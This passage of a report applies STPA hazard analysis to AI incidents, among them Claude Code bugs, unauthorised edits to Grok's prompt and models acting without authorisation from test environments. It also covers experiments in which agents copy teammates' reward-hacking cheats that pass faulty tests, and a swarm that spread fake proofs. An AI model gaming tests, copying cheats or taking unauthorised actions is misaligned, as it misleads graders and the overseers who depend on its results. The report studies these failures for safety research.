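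On March 26, Anthropic engineers made a change to reduce computing costs when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. In STPA's terms, this was a correct action applied for too long. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An end-to-end test could have caught the bug only if the tester left a session idle for over an hour and then kept working in it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

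The third change was a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing found no decline in performance. Anthropic released the instruction on April 16 and withdrew it four days later, after one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop for two models. Although the harm was modest, this is the clearest "passed" case in any of these reports, because the company had tested the instruction's effect on performance and found the decline only later.

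Anthropic said it would test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, release risky changes gradually and have more employees use the exact public version. Using that version would not have exposed the bug on its own, because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions there too.

### Who could change Grok's instructions

A change to a system prompt can reach every user within minutes, so it matters a lot who can make one. In 2025, xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, had three incidents involving such changes.

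| Date | Change | Who made it, and what review applied | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | An instruction to ignore sources that say Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | One employee, who did not ask anyone for confirmation | xAI removed the instruction |
| May 14 | An instruction to give a specific response on a political topic | Someone who got around the existing review of prompt changes | xAI reversed the change, began to publish its prompts and promised stricter controls and round-the-clock monitoring |
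| July 7 | A code update that brought back old instructions | xAI described a change to "upstream" code, which feeds into the chatbot, and named nobody | xAI removed the old code and restructured the system |

xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin gave the February explanation. The company had not reviewed the instruction. Users found it in Grok's prompt, which was open to inspection (Fortune, 2025).

By May, xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone circumvented it to make a change, according to the company statement reproduced by VentureBeat. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) connects the change with Grok's replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Because one person could skip the review, it depended on everyone choosing to follow it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*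 describes xAI's plan to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review.

In July, the unwanted instructions came through other code. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update had unexpectedly included instructions the company no longer intended to use, which changed how Grok interpreted posts on X. The update was live for 16 hours. If xAI's explanation is right, controls on editing the prompt could have prevented the incident only if they also covered every program that adds text to it. The old instructions had also stayed in the code after they were no longer needed, much like the rules without a named owner that Carlucci and colleagues found in public documents.

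*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports another possible cause: over the July 4 weekend, xAI deliberately added a public instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok posted antisemitic comments soon afterwards. Musk blamed the chatbot for being too compliant with users' prompts. All three causes could have contributed.

The kind of miss depends on which explanation is correct. Earlier model evaluations could not have tested the February and May instructions because nobody had written them yet, and the same applies if an accidental code update caused the July posts. If the public July instruction caused them, xAI could have tested the model with the new wording before release, since that change was planned. The miss would then be "untested" or "passed", depending on whether anyone did. xAI's explanations are also the least detailed of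 the four. xAI says how two of the changes got past people, but gives little basis for judging why the review was so easy to avoid.

### The hindsight objection

A reader could object that hindsight can make any incident fit a control loop. Every incident involves a decision by someone who lacked some information, so an analyst can always label it "missing feedback" and count it as support for the theory. The hazard classes are also flexible. An analyst could classify the dropped tokens as an interface fault, an unsafe interaction or, less plausibly, a misconfiguration of the compiler.

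This objection is valid but limited. The fact that someone can draw a control loop around an incident is very weak evidence that the loop explains it. But an explanation is more credible if some finding could have contradicted it, and several of these explanations can be checked that way.

| Explanation | What would count against it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The open connection and inaccurate prompt caused the cybersecurity incidents | Similar behaviour where the internet access was intended | Partly against: Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a UK government test with deliberate internet access |
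| OpenAI lacked feedback about the GPT-4o update before release | A warning that reached the people who decided | Mostly against: testers had told them that the behaviour felt off |
| Anthropic's evaluations were too insensitive to detect the serving faults | More sensitive tests that also fail to tell a faulty version from a working one | For: Anthropic later developed tests that separate the two more reliably |
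| Old instructions caused Grok's July posts | Similar posts before the code update or after xAI removed the instructions | Unsettled: xAI had also changed the public prompt days earlier |

The cybersecurity incidents provide the best test because Anthropic could rerun part of what happened. In July, Anthropic explained that wrong information had led to a wrong belief, which then led to a harmful act. In the replays, changing the stated belief often left the act unchanged. This suggests that the explanation is incomplete, but the misconfiguration could still have been a necessary cause. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as one problem in the supply of evaluations instead of four separate model failures. Irregular's account partly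 supports this view because models from several of its customers targeted the same real website. But a shared environment can also expose a weakness that the models share, so both explanations could be true.

An analyst could defend the OpenAI explanation by saying that the decision-makers had a flawed process model, because they thought user preference was a good guide. That description is reasonable, but the objection warns against exactly this switch from "they lacked feedback" to "they misread the feedback" as soon as the facts require it. The analyst should choose one explanation before looking at who knew what. The choice also affects the repair, since a company that lacks feedback needs another test, while one that misreads it needs a different rule for deciding.

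The framework would look less useful if there were many incidents in which the model caused harm even though the configuration matched the operator's intentions and the people in charge had accurate information and enough time to act. None of these four is clearly of that kind, but four cases chosen for their detailed reports can't show that such incidents are rare. Developers also decide what to publish and how to explain it, and a wrong setting may be easier to admit than a badly behaved model. Anthropic's July report favoured configuration as the explanation and its September report corrected this, but few companies have published a second investigation of the same events.

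Later incidents are a somewhat better check on the explanation, because they played no part in forming it. If Anthropic's problems in 2025 came partly from testing something other than what users received, similar problems should recur wherever that gap remained. They did in Claude Code in 2026, in a different layer of the product and with different bugs. Grok's instructions also went wrong again after each repair, in a way the repair may not have covered. This supports the view that the causes were organisational, but the prediction is easy to meet, because large software products have faults all the time and some would resemble earlier ones by chance.

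A list of hazards written before an incident would be better evidence. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues noted that it was unclear from their sources who writes the rules for an AI agent's sandbox. The next month, Anthropic disclosed that models had reached the internet from test environments that neither it nor its partner had properly checked. The resemblance is suggestive, but the earlier analysis concerned a developer's internal coding agent, whereas the open connection was in a partner's test environment. Carlucci and colleagues had also listed about 50 gaps, so some later incident was likely to match one of them.

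## Experiments, exercises and pilots that test the method

System-level analysis assumes that parts that behave acceptably alone can behave badly together, and that a structured analysis will find most of the resulting hazards with reasonable effort. Researchers can test both claims without waiting for an accident. Experiments with teams of AI agents support the first claim, at least for some models. There is less evidence for the second, and most of it comes from people who developed the method or use it in their own work.

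### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents cheat more when they can see one another's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. Most used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the last few included five other commercial models. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

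Each agent received a programming problem with a test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions told the agent not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent either submitted correct code that failed or reported the fault. Agents cheated by making the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. This is a form of reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score.

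In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. An automatic check usually labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. The check therefore labelled cheats "accepted" and correct code "rejected". The results below are for gpt-5.6-luna and come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

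| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A cheat with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

In STPA's terms, the automatic check is a controller with a wrong process model, because it treats a passed test as proof of correct work. Its label then gives false feedback to every agent that opens the record, so one faulty test can affect a whole team.

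The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Timing also mattered, and a warning that arrives after the record has accepted a cheat is a mistimed control action. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 82% of agents cheated if the record had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the record left it unlabelled.

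Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments on records, because a problem that leads more agents to cheat also gives more agents a cheating neighbour. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

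### Whether a test of one agent could show the same thing

Vaid concludes that evaluating agents in isolation misses this behaviour, but the experiments support a slightly narrower conclusion, because the first-round cheating came from the wording of the team instructions rather than from having teammates. In that round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work, 33% of team agents cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did.

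A single agent will also copy a cheat it takes to be its own. When the record labelled an accepted cheat as the agent's earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when it labelled the same cheat as a teammate's. A tester could therefore produce most of the effect with one agent and one planted file, so the hazard is "untested" rather than "out of reach" for any evaluation that leaves the file out. But a tester would probably think of planting the file only after learning that the product has a shared record with labels.

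A model's score without an accepted cheat in view was a poor guide to its behaviour with one.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

An evaluator who looked only at the first column would have rated gpt-4.1 the safest of the three, although with 78 agents in each condition its lead over gpt-5.6-terra could be chance. After one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 was clearly worse. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

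Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often one would arise unprompted. That happened at least once, when Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. According to tbreak, a technology news site, one agent found a hole in the program that checked proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints. A forum post about the paper, skybrian's *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, adds that nobody monitored the complaint box, which is an example of missing feedback. The research was a case study rather than a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how the same agents would have behaved alone.

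Anderson similarly concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, from three incidents outside the laboratory, that groups of agents often lack safety properties that each agent has individually. But combining models with scaffolds or other agents does not always make them less safe. Two of the three scaffolds that Gringras tested barely changed models' average safety scores, and honest agents in Vaid's networks limited cheating to 12% when they posted warnings.

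### A wargame on a drone system

These experiments show that hazards can arise from combination, but not that analysts would find them. The Software Engineering Institute's wargame, which Walsh and colleagues presented in March 2026, tests this most directly. It used STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA that treats deliberate attacks as another cause of unsafe control actions.

The exercise concerned a drone swarm that watches the perimeter of a military base. One person supervises the drones with help from an AI agent and a model that recognises objects in images. A defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. An attacking team, which had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified form of the same method to look for ways past those protections.

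| Result | Count |
|---|---|
| Losses that both teams listed | 4 of 4 |
| Attackers' hazards that the defenders had also listed | 5 of 6 |
| Attacks that the defenders had anticipated | 10 of 21 |
| Attacks that were at least partly successful | 10 of 21 (3 fully, 7 partly) |

The teams agreed closely on losses and hazards, except that the defenders overlooked the possibility that a drone becomes uncontrollable. They agreed much less on attacks. Walsh and colleagues attribute the agreement to the fact that hazards do not depend on how engineers build a system. There are many more attacks to think of because they do depend on the design. The handbook's claim of completeness applies to the four ways an action can be unsafe, but an analyst may still miss some of the paths to each one.

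The 21 attacks were not a random sample of all possible attacks. If they had been, the defenders would have anticipated about 48% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 68%. The true share could be higher if the attackers concentrated on weak points, or lower if both teams had the same blind spots because they used the same method.

The slides do not report how many of the ten successful attacks the defenders had failed to anticipate, and the totals are consistent with any number from none to all ten. The teams also seem to have judged most outcomes by reasoning, though Walsh and colleagues concluded that only practical testing could settle the result of at least one attack. They also conclude that the method lets defenders anticipate attacks, and the defenders did anticipate 10 of 21. The most important limitation is that no team defended the system without STPA-Sec,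 so it is impossible to tell whether that is a good result.

### Google's pilot on conventional software

Google first used STPA in 2020, to look for faults in ordinary software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites Falzone and Thomas's 2021 account of Google's pilot. Two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects and estimated that finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

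The estimate relies on hindsight, because those incidents had already happened and engineers who know how a system failed will recognise the relevant defect more easily. It also assumes that someone would have fixed the defect in time. Both authors have a stake in the method, since Falzone facilitates STPA at Google and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

Google has since published two cases in more detail. One concerns a program that lowers a service's allowance of computing resources when the service does not use all of it. In 2021, the program received a figure that was far too low for one important service. It calculated a new allowance smaller than the service needed, then held the change for several weeks so that somebody could object, but nobody received notice of it. The program then applied the change and caused a significant outage. Google's engineers observed in 2024 that they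 had put much more effort into the calculation than into the feedback that supplied its numbers. The program did what its designers intended, just as the support model did with the $2 refund limit. The engineers do not say when they analyzed this program, so their analysis cannot count as a prediction of the outage.

The other case is closer to a prediction. Engineers were designing a system to copy road closures from an outside supplier onto Google Maps. The system would compare each new file of closures with the previous file and send only the differences to the map. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, describe the flaw that STPA exposed:

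1. A new file includes a closure on 25th Street, and the system tries to add it to the map.
2. The update fails, so the map still shows the street as open.
3. The next file also includes the closure. The system finds no difference from the previous file and does nothing.

The street would have stayed open on the map until the supplier removed the closure. The program that compares files would have worked as designed, but the design assumed that the previous file always matched the map. The engineers found this flaw before anyone had written the code and fixed it by rewriting the design document.

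Klein and colleagues count this as an incident that STPA prevented. The flaw was real, but nobody can know whether a code review or an ordinary test would have caught it before launch. A tester who made one update fail and then sent a second file would have seen the problem immediately.

Five engineers spent about 27 hours in total using STPA to find and fix seven design flaws, or just under four hours per flaw, according to *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, a Google podcast episode in which two of the company's engineers discuss the method. But they examined only about 20% of the control structure. If flaws were spread evenly, around 28 more would remain in the rest. The true number is probably lower, because analysts tend to begin with the parts that worry them most. Klein says Google rarely completes an STPA, usually because the first fifth produces so much to fix. Stopping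 there is a sensible use of engineers' time, but it gives up the thoroughness that is supposed to distinguish STPA from a good design review.

### An audit of a disappointing project

Successes are more likely than failures to be presented at conferences. Thomas and Young (2026) partly offset this bias in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, which describes their audit of a government-funded project. The project had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without producing what its sponsor expected.

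The auditors compared the project with a technical standard for STPA and scored 70 items from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). They gave 57 items a 0, ten a 1 and one a 2, and the remaining two did not apply. The project earned 12 of a possible 204 points. The low score is partly unfair, because the standard appeared only in March 2025 and the project may well have started earlier.

Thomas and Young describe the engineers as talented and experienced. They attribute the result to the lack of an experienced STPA facilitator, formal training and a plan for the analysis. The engineers used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the required work. By contrast, the US Air Force had training and a facilitator when it spent one to two weeks applying STPA before a flight test of an aircraft flown by AI.

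The diagnosis is plausible, but if supporters credit STPA whenever a project succeeds and blame the team whenever one fails, no result can count against the method. Thomas helped develop STPA and Young created STPA-Sec, and they propose remedies including education, facilitators and certification. An auditor without ties to STPA might have asked whether a method that talented engineers can misapply for years is too hard to use.

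If audited against the standard, the shortened analyses of AI products by Schulker and by Doshi and colleagues would probably count as partial applications of STPA. They still identified real hazards, so an incomplete STPA can be useful, but a hazard's absence from one of them is weak evidence that a full analysis would also miss it.

### How much depends on the analyst

Two competent analysts can apply STPA correctly to the same product and get different results. Rismani and colleagues point out that analysts use judgement at every step, in deciding what counts as a loss, where the system ends, which components are controllers and what makes an action unsafe. In the refund example, an analyst who draws the boundary around the retailer will list the mistyped limit, but only one who also includes the developer will notice that the developer never hears about it.

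There is little published evidence on how much results vary between analysts. The wargame's teams differed mainly on attacks, but they also had opposite goals and unequal information. Tetteh and colleagues found that language models given the same description differed fivefold in the number of unsafe control actions they identified. None of the analyses of language-model products had several independent human teams analyze the same design, which would be the obvious way to measure how much the results depend on the analyst.

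If the variation is large, several short analyses may find more than one long one. Suppose that each team has a probability *p* of finding any particular hazard and that the teams' omissions are independent. Then *k* teams together find it with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each team independently found hazards at the defenders' rate in the wargame (*p* = 0.48), two teams would together find 73% of hazards and three would find 86%. Teams with the same training would overlap more than independent teams, so a second team with a different background should add more than a second team of STPA specialists.

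Additional teams cost money, but the reported staff time for a single analysis is modest. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months.

| Project | Effort | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first pilot | Two engineers, part-time, five months | Defects linked to at least four major incidents |
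| Google Maps road closures | About 27 hours among five engineers | Seven design flaws |
| Generative-AI training programme | About 50 hours | An accurate analysis, but not an exhaustive one |
| AI-flown aircraft | One to two weeks | An analysis before the flight test |
| Government information system | Several years | 57 of 68 applicable items not addressed |

These figures measure different things, since only some include the cost of fixing the flaws. None appears to include the years of experience a good facilitator needs. Still, they suggest that a company running a language-model product could afford a partial STPA, and that spending longer on one does not by itself make it better.

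### Hazards without likelihoods

Without estimates of how likely each hazard is, an operator with a list of 50 will struggle to decide which to fix first. Google's engineers avoid probabilities because they rarely have enough data to estimate them accurately. They rank loss scenarios partly by how many ways each can occur, and more by how much each would cost to prevent.

Ranking repairs by cost can mislead. Suppose a $1,000 repair would prevent a $5,000 loss that happens about once a century, and a $10,000 repair would prevent a $50,000 loss that happens every two years. The first saves an average of $50 a year and the second saves $25,000. Counting the ways a loss can happen can also mislead, because one common path can matter more than ten rare ones.

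Experiments can supply part of the missing number. In Vaid's team experiment, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If a share *e* of a company's agents see an accepted cheat, and they behave like Vaid's, the share that cheat is

C = 0.94 × e + 0.04 × (1 − e)

When 1% of agents see one, about 5% cheat, and when half of them do, 49% cheat. The experiment provides the two rates, but *e* depends on how the company grades work and who can read the results, which an analyst can learn from the control structure and the logs. Little is known about such figures in practice. Anthropic has warned that agents may come to interact with one another more than with people before anyone understands how to make those interactions go well.

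### Would broader tests find the same hazards?

Vaid's study also provides the best argument against system-level analysis. Vaid found the spread of cheating by running agents together and counting, not by deriving it from a control structure. If evaluators tested whole products, with shared records, live settings and real users, they might find the same hazards as STPA and also measure how often they occur. A separate exercise on paper would then add little.

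*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that require a series of tool calls and offer shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured cheating on programming tasks in a plain scaffold and in three commercial coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex. Vaid recommends that evaluators also let agents see other agents' graded work.

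The objection is largely right for hazards that a tester can set up and score, such as the calendar agent's leak, the $2 refund limit and the copied cheats. Some tests for these hazards would also take less work than a full STPA, and their results would be easier for an outsider to check.

The objection is weaker when there is no working system to test yet. The road-closure system existed only as a document when the engineers found its flaws, and they estimated that fixing the same problems after launch would have taken months. The objection is also weaker for facts about an organisation, such as who has authority to pause a product. A drill could reveal these, but a drill that includes managers and approval procedures is hard to distinguish from system-level analysis.

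Nobody can try every combination of tools and settings, so the main disagreement is about how to choose what to test. Somebody has to think of making a map update fail, or of leaving an accepted cheat where other agents will read it. Such ideas can come from STPA, experience, past incidents or automated search, and nobody has shown that STPA gives testers better ideas than the other sources.

Analysts need tests too, because a sensible safety constraint may not work. Vaid's AI reviewer did its job almost perfectly, but a third of the agents still cheated. An analyst worried about copied cheats might well have required such a reviewer to check every submission and considered the hazard controlled. Vaid's recommendation to accept code only after it passes hidden tests also needs checking. In *EvilGenie*, hidden tests added little to the detection of cheating, while a language model judge worked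 very well in clear cases.

### The missing comparison

Researchers could settle the dispute by giving the same deployment to system-level analysts and model evaluators, then scoring each group's findings against what later goes wrong. No published study of a language-model product appears to have done this.

The nearest precedent comes from aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which about 20 experts from aviation authorities and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by standard methods. Both sets of findings were then compared with safety events and weaknesses that had emerged in operation, which neither group had known about. The experts using STPA found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked.

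Hiding the outcomes until both analyses were complete is a major strength of this design. The results are still hard to interpret, because a second team will often find something the first missed, whatever its method. The conclusions also come from surveys of the participants, who had time for only limited projects. Thomas co-developed STPA, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the US Federal Aviation Administration. The project compared STPA with other kinds of safety assessment, so it does not show how STPA would compare with modern tests of an AI product.

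A study for language-model products could work as follows:

1. An operator records the full state of a deployment, including its settings, staffing and contracts.
2. Three teams receive the same information, access and hours. One uses STPA, one designs and runs tests, and one brainstorms without a set method.
3. Each team deposits a dated list of hazards, with the conditions for each and an estimate of its likelihood over the next year.
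4. The operator records every incident and near miss during that year.
5. Judges who do not know which team wrote an entry decide whether it describes an incident.

The study needs the brainstorming team as a comparison because any group of intelligent people who spend 50 hours thinking about a product will find some hazards. The judges would also need a strict rule for deciding whether an entry matches an incident. "Staff may misread feedback" fits almost any incident, so each entry should have to name the controller, the action and the context. The study should also report how many entries matched nothing, because long lists match more incidents by chance. This may have happened with the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues listed.

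A harder problem is that if the operator fixes a hazard on one team's list, the incident never happens and the team gets no credit for finding it. Leaving a serious hazard in place for the study would be unacceptable. The operator could instead ask an independent tester to confirm each serious hazard before fixing it, and count the confirmed ones separately.

The study would also need many incidents. For example, STPA might identify 70% of them in advance and testing 50%, with 30% identified only by STPA and 10% only by testing. Researchers would then need about 76 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Few operators will have that many serious incidents in a year, so the study would have to involve several operators or include near misses.

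Researchers could get an answer sooner by using past incidents. They would give each team only the documents that existed before the incident, as in the aviation project. Well-known cases are unsuitable because analysts have read about them, and the language models that many analysts now use were trained on accounts of them. Developers and operators have records of incidents they never published, which would make a fairer test.
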